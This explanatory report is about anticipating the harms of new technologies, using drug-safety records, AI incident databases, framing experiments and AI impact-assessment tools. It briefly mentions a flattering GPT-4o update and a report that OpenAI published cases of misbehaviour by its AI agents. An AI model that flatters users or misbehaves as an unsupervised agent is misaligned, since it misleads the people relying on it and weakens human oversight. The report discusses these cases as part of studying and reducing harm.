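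Adding a reviewer who notices different failures helps much more than adding another similar one. A sixth reviewer like the first five would raise the share of failures the team finds by about 3 percentage points. A sixth who could spot 30% of the failures the first five can't see would add 12 points from those alone.

The 40% is only an assumption. The hospital teams missed 41% and 34% of the reported incidents, but a larger team of the same kind might have caught some of those. A search of existing records could also take the newcomer's place. In the antibiotic study, searching the hospitals' own incident reports would have put missed doses on the list.

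## Records of use and harm after release

Unlike the hospital teams, a company with a new product has no incident records to search until people start using it. Medicines are a good case for judging how much those records add, because the law requires far more testing before sale for a medicine than for an app or a toaster.

### Safety actions on new medicines

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved 222 new drugs from 2001 to 2010. Joseph Ross of Yale and his colleagues followed them until February 2017 and found that 71 (32%) had at least one safety action, according to The Hospitalist's *Postmarket safety events common in FDA-approved drugs*. These actions included 61 added boxed warnings (the FDA's most serious kind), 59 safety communications and three withdrawals from the market. The median time from approval to the first action was 4.2 years.

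Cancer drugs with accelerated approval seem to have done much worse. The FDA grants this approval to drugs for serious diseases on early evidence, such as a shrinking tumour, before anyone knows whether patients live longer. Mooghali, Wallach and colleagues found that 36 (69%) of the 52 cancer drugs approved this way from 2011 to 2020 later had a safety action (*Postmarket Safety Actions for Novel Oncology Drugs Granted FDA’s Accelerated Approval*, 2026).

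However, they also counted ordinary additions to the warnings on a drug's label, which Ross did not, and 33 of the 52 drugs had one. Only six drugs got a new boxed warning, four were the subject of a safety communication and two left the market. So at most 12 of the 52 (23%) had an action of the kind Ross counted. This lower figure doesn't show that the drugs were safer, because they had been on sale for less time. But the wider definition probably explains most of the gap between 32% and 69%. *Postmarket Safety Outcomes for New Molecular Entity (NME) Drugs* (Pinnow, Amr and colleagues, 2018) also counted label changes, and found them for 195 of 278 new drugs of all kinds (70%).

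A safety action is not always a surprise. In Japan, a company that launches a drug must list its important identified risks, for which there is good evidence, and its important potential risks, which are only suspected. Ishiguro, Sazawa and Nonaka (2025), in *Longitudinal Descriptive Analysis of Dynamic Changes in Safety Concerns*, compared these lists at approval and eight years later for 38 drugs. The lists began with 155 identified risks and 119 potential ones. Over the eight years they gained 43 identified risks, of which 14 had been on the list of potential risks from the start and 29 were new. This gives two figures for coverage:

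- Coverage of all risks identified by year eight = (155 + 14) ÷ 198 = 85%
- Coverage of risks identified after approval = 14 ÷ 43 = 33%

The second figure is a better measure of foresight, because the first mostly counts harms for which the companies already had good evidence. Even 33% may be too high, since Ishiguro and colleagues left out drugs that went off sale within eight years, and those may have had the worst unexpected harms. Only 14 of the 119 suspicions (12%) had been confirmed. None of the other 105 had been dropped, so nobody knows yet how many were wrong.

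Regulators sometimes respond to a harm that may not exist. Varenicline, which helps people stop smoking, went on sale after trials with 4,690 patients showed no sign of serious psychiatric harm. Reports of such harm followed, and the FDA eventually added a boxed warning. It later removed the warning because, as *Varenicline and Nicotine Replacement Use* explains, further trials and studies did not confirm the danger. Giving up smoking can itself make people anxious or depressed, so doctors would probably have sent in some of these reports even if the drug were harmless.

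### Why testing misses rare harms

If testers find no cases of a harm among *n* people, the true rate could still be as high as about 3 ÷ *n*. Statisticians call this the rule of three. If a harm affects 1 user in 1,000, each test user has a 99.9% chance of avoiding it, and the chance that 3,000 test users all avoid it is 0.999³⁰⁰⁰, or about 5%. By convention, researchers rule out a rate only if the chance of finding no cases at that rate is below 5%. A test that finds no cases among 3,000 people therefore can't rule out a rate of about 1 in 1,000, which would mean a million cases among a billion users.

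Most medicines go on sale after smaller tests than that. *Safety population size and duration of exposure prior to approval* (Bouwman, Leufkens and colleagues, 2026) reports how many people had taken each of 498 new medicines before the European Union approved it. The table applies the rule of three to the median counts, and to the 100 people who, under a 1994 international guideline, should take a long-term medicine for a full year before approval.

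| | People tested | Highest rate still possible | Cases per million users at that rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-year minimum for long-term medicines | 100 | 1 in 33 | 30,000 |
| Median medicine for a rare disease | 333 | 1 in 111 | 9,000 |
| Median medicine for other diseases | 1,787 | 1 in 596 | 1,700 |
| Median vaccine | 9,772 | 1 in 3,257 | 300 |

These are upper limits, and the true rate may be zero. Few medicines for rare diseases reach a million people, so a small test matters less for them. The first row is the most worrying because millions of people may take a long-term medicine for decades, but a harm that needs a year to develop could show up only in the few test participants who took it that long.

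The rule also holds only if testers would notice a case. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises readers who see a claim of no harmful effects to ask how thoroughly the researchers looked for them. A trial of thalidomide in a million people, none of them pregnant, would have revealed nothing about birth defects.

Harms that people already suffer for other reasons are even harder to detect. Suppose 10 in 1,000 people of a certain age have a heart attack each year, and a new drug raises this to 12. In a year-long trial with 1,500 people on the drug and 1,500 on a placebo, there would likely be about 18 heart attacks in the drug group and 15 in the placebo group, a difference most doctors would attribute to chance. But if a million patients took the drug, it would cause 2,000 extra heart attacks a year.

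AI developers can run far more tests than drug companies, because a computer can run a million test conversations overnight. If none of them goes wrong, the rule of three gives an upper limit of 3 in a million. A service with a billion conversations a day could still have 3,000 bad ones. This limit holds only if the test conversations resemble real ones, and makers are often wrong about how people will use their products.

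### Uses that the makers did not plan

American telephone companies first promoted the telephone for business and household errands, and many of their managers considered chatting a misuse. According to the sociologist Claude Fischer, a Seattle manager listened in on a sample of calls from a residential exchange in 1909 and classed 30% of them as "purely idle gossip", which he hoped to reduce. The industry did not advertise the telephone for friendly conversation in earnest until the 1920s.

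In 1878 Thomas Edison published a list of ten uses for the phonograph. It included music, the use that made the machine famous, but ranked it fourth. Dictation came first, so a reader of the list would have prepared for a machine used mainly to dictate letters.

It is harder to establish what OpenAI expected people to do with ChatGPT. The company released it in November 2022 as a research preview, partly to learn from users, and the sample conversations in its announcement included fixing a program and writing a note to a neighbour. In May 2025, explaining what had gone wrong with the flattering GPT-4o update, OpenAI wrote that people had started to use ChatGPT for "deeply personal advice", which it had seen less of a year earlier and had not made a primary focus. OpenAI had partly anticipated this use, since its August 2024 safety report on GPT-4o discussed the risk that users would rely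 on the model emotionally. Like Edison, the company seems to have foreseen an important use but given it too low a priority.

Use of ChatGPT has moved away from work. A study by OpenAI and academic economists found that work made up about 47% of messages in June 2024 and 27% a year later, as Gizmodo reported. The number of work messages still grew, according to ITPro's *OpenAI just revealed what people really use ChatGPT for*, but other messages grew faster. The share kept falling until at least December 2025. Axios' *More personal ChatGPT use could boost ads* (2026) points out that this could hurt OpenAI's sales to businesses, because people who used their own accounts at work had often persuaded their employers to buy the product. Some of the fall may come from employees moving to business accounts, which OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026) excludes.

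Self-expression was a small part of use in the 2025 study. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella (2026) found much more of it in *How People Use ChatGPT*. They paid 1,252 people in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan to share their complete ChatGPT histories, a total of 202,590 conversations between December 2022 and February 2026. Personal use made up 55–64% of conversations in each country. The share of conversations in which people mainly expressed themselves rose from a few percent to roughly a fifth.

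This happened mostly because the same people changed what they did. Among 449 long-standing users, the expressive share was 13.7 percentage points higher in their last three active months than in their first three, and it rose for 81% of them. People who had joined at different times changed in parallel, so the rise may have been due to newer models as much as to growing familiarity. Either way, a trial in early 2023 would have shown very little of the rise.

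Not all of this fifth of conversations was emotional support, however, because Roy Chowdhury and Garimella count a message as expressive if the user shares emotions, statements or reflections. OpenAI counts only messages that ask for nothing. One of the two researchers read 400 of the expressive conversations and found that nearly all included a request. For example, one person listed their symptoms and then asked what a newly prescribed medicine does. A company that treats emotional conversations and requests for information as separate problems would handle such a case badly.

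The figure also depends heavily on whose conversations researchers collect. According to *How People Use ChatGPT in Australia* (2026), self-expression made up 41% of non-work conversations in an Australian sample and 11% in OpenAI's global data. The Australian sample came from WildChat, a public collection of conversations from people who chose to use a different interface and who may not be typical. The donors in the other study were mostly young men who do small online jobs for pay. Heavy users may also differ from light ones. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025) describes a trial in which small talk was the main category whose share rose with the amount of use.

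Unexpected uses can be missed even in a complete record of use. OpenAI sorts conversations into 24 topics, and Roy Chowdhury and Garimella warn that categories like these capture unanticipated uses less readily than those the product's designers expected. When they used software to group the conversations by content instead, they found clusters about religion in Nigeria and Pakistan, earning money online in India and Pakistan, and self-reflection in Brazil. Under OpenAI's scheme, a question about symptoms and one about religious practice could both count as "practical guidance".

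### Records of AI incidents

Usage data rarely show whether anyone was harmed. To study harm, researchers use incident databases, which collect reports of harms and near misses. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (Jiao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) draws on three public databases to study 1,331 incidents in which AI harmed a child or could plausibly have done so. It classifies each incident by the failure most directly involved.

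| Main failure | Incidents | Share |
|---|---|---|
| How people or organisations deployed the system | 779 | 59% |
| Misuse | 297 | 22% |
| The model's own behaviour | 196 | 15% |
| Handling of private data | 59 | 4% |

In one case of misuse, pupils at a school in Almendralejo, Spain, used a commercial app to make nude images of their classmates from ordinary photographs. The girls had never used the app, so safeguards for its users could not have protected them. In a case that counts as a model failure, a weapons detector at a school near Baltimore flagged a bag of crisps as a gun, and armed police handcuffed a pupil. The software made an ordinary mistake, but nobody had to check the alarm before the police responded.

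Jiao and colleagues conclude that tests of a model alone cannot anticipate the harms most often documented for children. That is plausible, but the 15% may be too low. The two people who classified the incidents agreed only moderately about which failure was to blame, so Jiao and colleagues call those findings provisional. Most of the evidence also came from news and legal reports, and a journalist can easily discover that a company offered a chatbot to 13-year-olds but would struggle to find a fault in the chatbot's training.

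The study also does not show how many of these harms were unanticipated, because it did not record what the makers had foreseen. For example, a company that sells an app for undressing people in photographs could easily have foreseen what happened in Almendralejo.

The lack of technical detail is a general problem. The founders of the AI Incident Database took inspiration from aviation, where specialist investigators examine accidents and publish what they find. *From Incidents to Insights* (Richards, Benn and Zilka, 2025), which examined all 962 incidents then in the database, explains that it relies mainly on press reports instead. The database's editors began recording official responses from developers and other responsible organisations in 2023, but only 5.8% of new incidents have had one.

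Developers can supply details that journalists cannot. Fortune reported that by mid-October 2026, OpenAI had published 19 cases of misbehavior by its AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks with little supervision. Most of the cases dated from May or June. In such reports, a developer can explain what an agent was trying to do and which safeguard failed, but the developer still decides what to include.

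### What the records leave out

The press is more likely to report sudden and alarming events. Sexual images and sexual exploitation account for 447 of the 1,331 child-related incidents, but Jiao and colleagues warn that this doesn't show they are more common than emotional dependence on a chatbot, which develops slowly and in private. The databases also rely mostly on English-language sources, so they probably miss many incidents in non-English-speaking countries.

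Voluntary reports are a poor guide to how common a harm is, even in medicine, where reporting systems are much older. According to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, official guidance tells drug companies not to use the rate of these reports to state how often a side effect occurs. Doctors report only some of the cases they see, and the share is unknown.

A count of incidents also means little without the number of uses. Suppose a database has 100 incidents involving AI tutors one year and 300 the next, while the number of pupils using them grows from 10 million to 100 million. Incidents have tripled, but the rate has fallen from 10 per million pupils to 3. If the number of pupils had stayed the same, the rate would have tripled too. Someone who has only the database cannot tell which of these happened.

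Records of harm also grow when someone is required to look for it. For 13 of the 52 cancer drugs, the studies that the FDA required after accelerated approval included a safety analysis. Twelve of those drugs (92%) later had a safety action, compared with 24 of the other 39 (62%). Mooghali and colleagues suggest that active monitoring may help find harms. But the FDA may have asked for the analysis because it was already worried about those drugs, in which case they would have had more safety actions anyway.

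## Experiments on framing and on imagining failures

An incident record can show that a review missed something, but seldom why. Experimenters can help find the reason by giving two groups the same facts and changing one detail of the question. If the groups' answers differ, this is a framing effect, a change in judgement caused by the wording or scope of a question.

Choosing the wording of a result is different from choosing the boundary of a study, which determines the effects it covers. A surgeon can describe the same operation as having a 90% survival rate or a 10% death rate. A council sets a boundary when it studies a new road but leaves out the extra traffic in the next town.

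Framing and imagining failures both matter to a company about to release a chatbot to help teenagers with their homework. Suppose its review form covers only the model's outputs, such as wrong answers, offensive language and dangerous instructions. The form has no questions about users' habits, such as whether pupils will stop attempting problems themselves or stay up late talking to the chatbot.

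### How the wording changes a choice

The psychologists Tversky and Kahneman (1981), in *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*, asked 152 people to choose between two programmes to fight an imaginary disease expected to kill 600 Americans. Programme A would save 200 people. Programme B had a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. Most people (72%) chose A. Another 155 people were offered the same options, described in terms of deaths. Either 400 people would die, or there was a one-third chance that nobody would die and a two-thirds chance that all 600 would. Only 22% of this group chose the certain option.

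The effect has held up well. In 2014 the Many Labs project repeated the experiment with 36 samples and found an effect about half as large as the original, but still substantial. FORRT's *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*, an entry in a catalogue of replications, lists four successful replications. One found the effect with both real and invented diseases, but at least one other tested how people value information and didn't involve disease.

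Psychologists still disagree about what causes the framing effect. One possible cause is that each description omits part of the outcome. "200 people will be saved" leaves out the 400 who die, and "400 people will die" leaves out the 200 who live. DeKay and Dou (2024), in *Risky-Choice Framing Effects Result Partly From Mismatched Option Descriptions*, tested 81 variants of the problem and found that such omissions explain part of the effect, though earlier studies had suggested that they explain all of it. In a 2026 follow-up, *Risky-Choice Framing Effects Persist When Option Descriptions are Matched and Complete*, 477 people chose between fully described options, and the wording still affected their choices.

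The chatbot company could easily run into this. Suppose it expects to earn £10 million from an immediate launch, with a 20% chance of a scandal that would wipe out the whole sum. A delay for more testing would prevent the scandal but cost £2 million in sales. A manager could describe the choice in two ways:

- **As losses:** delay and lose £2 million for certain, or launch and face a 20% chance of losing £10 million.
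- **As gains:** delay and keep £8 million for certain, or launch and have an 80% chance of keeping £10 million.

The sums are identical, but if the directors are like Tversky and Kahneman's respondents, more of them will vote to launch when the sums are described as losses than when they are described as gains.

In this example, everyone already knows about the possible scandal. Wording can change what people decide to do about a harm they have listed, but when a harm is missing from the list, the reason is usually where they set the boundaries of what to consider.

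### The car that would not start

Engineers often draw the ways a system can fail as a fault tree, a diagram with the failure at the top and its possible causes branching out below. In *Facts vs. Fears*, Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein (1980) describe their experiment, published two years earlier, that tested whether people notice when a fault tree is missing branches.

In one experiment, 93 students saw a tree of reasons why a car might not start. Six branches (battery, starting system, fuel system, ignition system, other engine problems, and mischief such as vandalism) each listed specific faults, and a seventh covered "all other problems". The students estimated how many of every 100 failures came from each branch, attributing 19.5 to the starting system, 14.4 to the ignition system, 5.1 to mischief and 7.8 to "all other problems".

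Another 29 students got a tree without the starting, ignition and mischief branches, and were warned in the instructions that the categories probably didn't cover everything. Since the missing causes now belonged under "all other problems", the figure for that category should have risen from 7.8 to 46.8 (19.5 + 14.4 + 5.1 + 7.8), but it rose only to 14.0. The students assigned most of the missing failures to the branches they could see. The battery's share, for example, rose from 26.4 to 43.2.

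A third group of students had a tree without the battery, fuel and engine branches. The experimenters repeated the test with professional mechanics who averaged about 15 years of experience.

| | "Other" on the full tree | "Other" on the pruned tree | What it should have been | Part of the gap noticed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students, starting, ignition and mischief missing | 7.8 | 14.0 | 46.8 | 16% |
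| Students, battery, fuel and engine missing | 7.8 | 22.7 | 61.1 | 28% |
| Mechanics, starting, ignition and mischief missing | 6.0 | 21.5 | 44.1 | 41% |

The last column is the rise in "other" divided by the rise there should have been. Slovic and colleagues describe the mechanics as almost as insensitive to the omissions as lay people, which seems too harsh. On the same pruned tree, the mechanics allowed for 41% of the missing causes and the students for only 16%. Only 16 of the 29 mechanics saw the pruned tree, so the difference might be due to chance. But a later study, *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment*, also found that people who knew more about a subject were less biased by a pruned tree, though they still didn't adjust fully. Expertise probably helps, but even a mechanic with 15 years' experience can overlook most of the ignition faults left out of a tree.

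The students' answers also have more charitable explanations. A student who would have put a corroded cable under "starting system" may reasonably have put it under "battery" when that was the nearest heading. People also normally assume that whoever draws a diagram has included the main causes, so it was reasonable for students to trust it. Even if these explanations are right, the chatbot company still has a problem, because directors also assume that whoever wrote the review form included the main harms.

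Suppose that, on a complete form, the company's reviewers would attribute 40% of the likely harm to users' habits and 10% to "other". On the form that covers only outputs, "other" should get the combined 50%. If the reviewers are like the students who saw a gap of the same size, they will give it about 16%, and if they are like the mechanics, about 26%. They may also think the chatbot is safer overall. In a second car experiment, people who saw a pruned tree gave a lower overall probability of a starting failure than people who saw the full tree.

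None of this measures coverage directly, because the students were asked only to weigh the causes they were given and guess at the rest, not to think of causes themselves. The experiment shows that people who read an incomplete list tend not to notice the gaps, but it doesn't explain why the list's author left them.

Slovic and colleagues use real cases for that. At the Browns Ferry nuclear power station in Alabama, engineers had designed five emergency cooling systems to be independent but had run their cables close together, and in 1975 a single fire damaged all five. Dams and levees made floods rarer, but people then felt safe enough to build on the flood plain, and the average yearly loss became larger than before. An engineer who analysed only the dam would have missed this, just as the chatbot's reviewers would miss that a pupil no longer tries the problem first. Hindsight bias may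 make these omissions look more obvious than they were.

### Spelling out the causes

The 1978 study also found that students gave a branch more weight when it appeared as two separate branches. Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler later built a general account of such results, which they set out in *Support Theory* (1994). They proposed that people attach probabilities to descriptions of events, and that the same event can therefore get different probabilities under different descriptions. If *s* is the support for a description, meaning the strength of the evidence that it brings to mind, then:

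Judged probability of A rather than B = *s*(A) ÷ (*s*(A) + *s*(B))

Spelling out A in parts reminds people of evidence they would otherwise have overlooked, so *s*(A) usually rises, and the judged probability of A rises with it. Spelling out B usually lowers the judged probability of A. In one of Tversky and Koehler's experiments, students put the chance that a randomly chosen death was due to natural causes at 58%. When other students judged heart disease, cancer and other natural causes separately, their estimates added up to 73%.

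On the chatbot's form, A might be "this product will seriously harm some users" and B "it will not". If a reviewer's support is 2 for harm and 8 for no harm, the judged probability of harm is 2 ÷ 10, or 20%. If the form instead divides harm into lost sleep, lost practice, dependence on the chatbot, and anything else, and each has a support of 1, the total for harm is 4. The judged probability then rises to 4 ÷ 12, or 33%, though the reviewer has learned nothing new about the product.

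The 33% estimate may be better than the 20% one if the reviewer had forgotten about sleep. But support theory doesn't establish which description is right, and a long enough list can make almost anything seem dangerous. Slovic and colleagues cite scientists who raised remote risks of genetic engineering in the 1970s and soon regretted it, because the public discussion made those risks seem much more likely than the evidence suggested. A premortem, in which a team assumes that its plan has failed and explains why, also makes failure easier to imagine, so it too can make risks seem more likely than they are.

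Steven Sloman and colleagues found in 2004 that describing a category with untypical examples can lower its judged probability. People thought death from "pneumonia, diabetes, cirrhosis or any other disease" less likely than death from "disease". A form that illustrates harm to users with three unusual accidents may therefore make harm seem less likely than a form with no examples.

For these reasons, a spelled-out list is more reliable for finding harms than for estimating their total probability. A reviewer who reads "lost sleep" on the form can check when teenagers use the company's existing products, and that evidence doesn't depend on how many harms the form lists.

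### When good news about benefits lowers the risk

People who think a technology is very useful also tend to think it is safe. Yet the more dangerous technologies on sale should, if anything, be more useful, because society usually bans things that are dangerous and useless. Finucane, Alhakami and colleagues (2000) proposed in *The Affect Heuristic in Judgments of Risks and Benefits* that people derive both judgements from a general good or bad feeling about the technology, a shortcut they called the affect heuristic.

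In one of their experiments, 219 American students rated the risks and benefits of nuclear power, natural gas and food preservatives on a ten-point scale, read a short passage about only the risks or only the benefits of each, and rated them again. Students who read that nuclear power had a good safety record lowered their rating of its risk from 7.48 to 6.61. They also raised their rating of its benefits from 5.25 to 6.02, although the passage hadn't mentioned benefits.

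Individual results varied a lot around the averages. Only half of the 657 passages moved the rating they were supposed to move, and the other rating also moved as predicted in only 45% of those cases, so the whole pattern appeared in just under a quarter of all cases.

Efendic, Chandrashekar and colleagues (2022), in *Risky Therefore Not Beneficial*, repeated this experiment with 1,552 people in the United States and Britain and got clearer results. The table gives the average change in the rating that the passage did not mention.

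| The passage said that | Rating it did not mention | Predicted change | Actual change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk is high | Benefit | Down | −1.01 |
| Risk is low | Benefit | Up | +0.74 |
| Benefit is high | Risk | Down | −0.62 |
| Benefit is low | Risk | Up | −0.14 |

Good news about benefits lowered the perceived risk, but bad news about benefits didn't raise it. Efendic and colleagues suggest that people may realise that useless things are seldom very dangerous, or that news about benefits stirs weaker feelings than news about risks. They also point out that neither experiment showed that feelings caused these effects. Some people may just take "risky" to mean "bad" and "beneficial" to mean "good".

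Whatever the mechanism, the order of a meeting could matter. If the chatbot's reviewers first see twenty slides on how much exam results will improve, they may score the harms lower than they would have before the presentation. Judging by the 0.62 points in the table, the shift is likely to be modest, but it could still move a borderline product below the score that triggers further testing. Reviewers could avoid it by scoring the harms before they see the business case, which would take almost no effort, though these experiments didn't test it.

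Time pressure may strengthen the tendency to rate beneficial technologies as low in risk. Finucane and colleagues also asked 54 Australian students to rate the risks and benefits of 23 technologies and activities, and gave half of them only about five seconds for each rating. For each item, they then calculated the correlation between the two ratings, where −1 is a perfect inverse relationship and 0 is none. The average was −0.37 for the students under time pressure and −0.12 for the rest.

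### Who draws the boundary

Unlike the people who removed the branches in the car experiment, those who set the boundaries of a real review often have a stake in whether anyone notices what was left out. Andy Stirling, who wants advisers to give governments several interpretations instead of one, argues that this makes the choice of frame political. Somebody has to decide which options to compare, which effects to count, whose experience is relevant and how much proof to require. There is no neutral way to make these decisions, and whoever makes them can do much to determine the review's conclusion. In a 2008 article, Stirling argued that this applies as much to public consultations as to expert analysis, because a sponsor can frame either to justify a decision it already prefers.

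In 2003, for example, a British trial found more weeds and insects in fields of genetically modified maize than in conventional fields, which seemed good for wildlife. But farmers had sprayed most of the conventional fields with atrazine, a weedkiller that the European Union was about to ban. Researchers later calculated that the ban would reduce the modified maize's advantage but not remove it. The trial did not compare the modified maize with organic maize, which would have been another test. An honest scientist could have chosen any of these comparisons, but a seed company and an organic farmer would have favoured different ones.

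The same is true of the chatbot. The engineers who built the model would naturally ask whether its outputs are safe, and they can answer that before the launch date. A head teacher might ask whether pupils learn more with the chatbot than without it, and a parent might ask what it replaces. If the form includes only the engineers' question, the company may never have to decide what to do about the other two, even if nobody meant to leave them out.

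Stirling's argument can be taken too far. Frames can be political without being equally good, and some findings hold under almost any choice of boundary. Lead would still have been poisonous however a committee had framed its study of leaded petrol. Critics of a technology also choose convenient frames, and every review has to leave some questions out. His argument best supports publishing the boundary along with the result, so that outsiders can see which questions the reviewers did not ask.

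### Students with minutes and teams with months

Most of these experiments took less than an hour, and the participants usually worked alone, had nothing at stake and couldn't look anything up. Critics have long argued that such tasks make human judgement look worse than it is. In *Bias in human judgement under uncertainty?*, Ayton and Pascoe review two forms of this complaint: that the tasks are unsuitable, and that experimenters judge the answers by the wrong standard.

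The complaint about tasks partly applies here. A student given a pruned fault tree can rely only on memory, whereas a product team can call a garage, search old complaints or watch teenagers use a prototype, and only one member needs to ask why the ignition system is missing. The correct answer is also clearer in the laboratory, because the experimenters removed the missing branches themselves. Nobody can be sure what a complete list of a new chatbot's possible problems would contain.

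But more time doesn't necessarily lead a team to consider more kinds of side effects. The team may spend six months filling in the form it received on the first day, and by the end the form's headings will seem natural.

Some evidence suggests that professionals can be overconfident even about problems in their own field. Slovic and colleagues describe a study in which seven internationally known engineers estimated how high an embankment could rise before the clay beneath it gave way. Each also gave a range that should have had a 50% chance of containing the true height, and all seven ranges missed it. If the ranges had really had a 50% chance of being right and the engineers' errors had been independent, the chance of all seven missing would have been under 1%. The errors were probably not independent, since the engineers were judging the same embankment and may have used similar methods.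 The study also covered only one embankment and asked the engineers to estimate a single number, whereas the chatbot's reviewers would have to think of the right question.

The laboratory results are a good reason to expect that a section on users' habits would improve the chatbot company's form, but a manager can't use them to estimate by how much.

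## Studies of developers and of the tools that prompt them

Computer scientists readily say that inventors should think about side effects, but few seem to do so regularly. For *That's important, but* (2023), Do, Pang and colleagues interviewed 20 researchers at North American universities whose work had led or could lead to systems for the general public. All 20 said that researchers should consider unintended consequences throughout a project, but none did so as a regular part of their work. Ten said they spent too little time on it, and four said they spent none.

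Most of them, eighteen in all, remembered at least one project of their own that had unintended consequences. One had put a language-processing prototype online, expecting hardly anyone to try it. The public sent it more than a million inputs designed to make it fail, and the researcher spent nights repairing it. Another read the Reddit comments on a video of their project, found a problem they had not thought of, and changed research topic.

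### Reasons for not looking

Do and colleagues identified two main barriers. The researchers had no method for foreseeing side effects, and their careers depended on publishing quickly. Some methods did exist, such as the Tarot Cards of Tech, a deck of prompts for designers, but none of the 20 researchers reported using one. On the time pressure, one researcher admitted that people want to keep going until they get results, not stop to think about consequences, which seems to fit what Merton called the "imperious immediacy of interest".

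Many also assumed somebody else would catch any problem. Several relied on their university's ethics board, but US rules require those boards to protect study participants and bar them from weighing the research's wider effects on society. PhD students relied on their supervisors, while some professors thought students were well prepared because they had taken ethics classes. Others thought their work was too well-intentioned or too far from the market to do harm, though none could say at what stage they would need to start worrying.

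People interviewed about ethics are likely to call it important, so the unanimous answer is weak evidence. The admissions of neglect are stronger evidence, because they made the speakers look worse. Evidence from companies also supports them. In *Farsight*, Wang, Kulkarni and colleagues (2024) asked ten Google employees what they thought about when writing prompts for AI applications. Three of the four with expertise in responsible AI usually considered harms, but none of the other six did.

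In a 2025 study of responsible AI (RAI), *I Don't Think RAI Applies to My Model*, Nahar, Yang and colleagues observed about 22 hours of meetings and working sessions at one technology organisation. The organisation's governance team had written forms and had trained and coached staff. The data scientists mostly ignored the forms, and one team filled them in afterwards to show clients that it had complied. When the observers asked about possible concerns, one data scientist immediately said the project had none.

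People who study innovation pay little attention to its harms either. For *Unintended and Undesirable Consequences of Innovation* (2009), Sveiby, Gripenberg and colleagues searched for articles with "innovation" in the title that studied undesirable consequences. They found 26, about one in every thousand articles on innovation, and the proportion had not changed since the 1960s. When they surveyed authors about the reasons, the highest-ranked explanations were researchers' bias in favour of innovation and the vested interests of their funding agencies.

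The neglect is probably less extreme than it appears, because people who study a harm seldom put "innovation" in their titles. An article on thalidomide and birth defects, for example, would not have counted. Sveiby and colleagues recognise that other fields discuss such harms in other terms, and think the separation between fields is itself dangerous.

Nassim Parvin and Anne Pollock also criticize the phrase "unintended consequences". In a passage that Do and colleagues quote, they argue that it may lead people "to abdicate responsibility for the perfectly foreseeable consequences of particular decisions". Their criticism is broader than de Zwart's complaint about ministers because it also covers harms that nobody foresaw but somebody could have with a little effort.

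One of the 20 researchers had worked on a computer vision project that made it easier for the US National Security Agency to spy on people. The researcher had not anticipated this, but accepted it because "that is kind of why they were funding us". The charge fits this example well, because the funder wanted the effect. It fits the language-processing prototype less well, since research demos rarely attract many people. Hindsight bias also makes it easy to call a harm "perfectly foreseeable" once it has happened.

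### Impact statements

One remedy is to make people write down the possible harms. In 2020 NeurIPS, one of the largest AI conferences, began to require a statement of each paper's broader impact, good and bad. Wang and colleagues report that several later analyses of these statements found that authors kept returning to a few topics, such as privacy and bias, and often gave no specifics and no plan for preventing the harm. According to Do and colleagues, authors also rarely said who should prevent it, and those who did often called for action in general rather than accepting responsibility themselves.

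Privacy and bias are common problems and worth mentioning, but a sentence such as "the model may be biased if its training data are biased" would be true of almost any paper. Such statements can be accurate and still cover few of the effects that a particular system will have. Model cards have a similar weakness because they emphasize technical risks.

The impact statements also came too late in the research. Some of the researchers whom Do and colleagues interviewed said that authors thought about impact only when writing the paper, after they had designed and built the system. One said that reviewers did not seriously consider the statements when deciding which papers to accept. Researchers must also describe the impact of their work in grant applications, where they have a reason to make it sound good. NeurIPS replaced the compulsory statement with a checklist in 2021.

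Companies and governments use longer forms, known as AI impact assessments. Some were mandatory by 2023, when *Assessing AI Impact Assessments* pointed out that they had received little testing. In that study, classroom teams each completed one of three well-known forms for an imaginary video chatbot, which was either general-purpose or designed to interview job candidates. The study concluded that such forms could help people imagine and reduce harms.

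### How the tools work

People filling in a form still have to come up with the answers themselves, so researchers have built tools that suggest answers. Most of these tools use language models.

Some tools generate ideas from a description of the product. AHA! (Buçinca and colleagues, 2023) lists the people a system might affect and writes short examples of how the system's failures could harm each of them. ExploreGen (Herdel, Šćepanović and colleagues, 2024) starts a step earlier, using a language model to list possible uses for a technology, including ones that researchers had overlooked, and to classify each by its level of risk under the European Union's AI Act. Starting with uses is sensible because makers often fail to foresee how people will use their products.

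The instructions to the model can be simple. *When and How AI Should Assist Brainstorming for AI Impact Assessment* (2026) prints those used in its own tool. The model must describe one risk in under ten words, including how the harm would come about. "Misclassifies resumes from non-English names as lower quality" is acceptable, but "Creates bias in the system" is not. For the homework chatbot, a good answer might be "Gives full solutions, so pupils stop attempting problems". The model must also assign the risk to one of six categories, such as malicious uses or misinformation. The categories are broad, but users, like the students with the pruned fault tree, may not notice what the categories leave out.

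Other tools search for reports of things that have already gone wrong. BLIP (2024) collects online articles about the undesirable consequences of digital technology, then summarises and sorts them. Farsight works inside the program where a developer writes prompts. If the prompt is for a therapy chatbot, for example, Farsight displays a warning symbol and news reports from the AI Incident Database about similar products. It finds these by converting the prompt and the reports into lists of numbers, which are similar when the texts have similar meanings. It also generates descriptions of possible uses, the people who might be affected and possible harms, which the developer can edit.

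Similar wording can be a poor guide to similar danger, however. Tang, Zhang and Huang (2026), in *RiskLens*, tried to improve on it by describing products and past incidents with the same eight features, such as the type of technology, the industry and the intended users. Their tool scores each incident's relevance to a new product:

Relevance = σ(weights of the matching features + 0.503 × text similarity + *b*)

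Here *b* is a constant, and the function σ converts the total into a score between 0 and 1. The total rises by 1.178 if the product and the incident involve the same type of technology, but by only 0.489 if people interact with both in the same way, such as by voice. The user then sees the five highest-scoring incidents, along with scenarios of how something similar could happen with the new product.

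For a digital wallet called Fryda, the tool suggested an incident in which users of Character.AI, a chatbot service, could see other people's private conversations. A search by text similarity alone returned a dispute about the images Adobe used to train its image generator. The chatbot incident seems much more useful, because a wallet also holds information its users want to keep private.

Nahar and colleagues thought that developers had stopped paying attention to familiar headlines about biased hiring software, so they built a system that writes "sticky" stories about the developer's own product. A sticky story is concrete, severe and surprising. In one, software that schedules lift repairs keeps postponing maintenance of the accessible lift because hardly anyone uses it, until the one employee who depends on it is stuck inside for hours.

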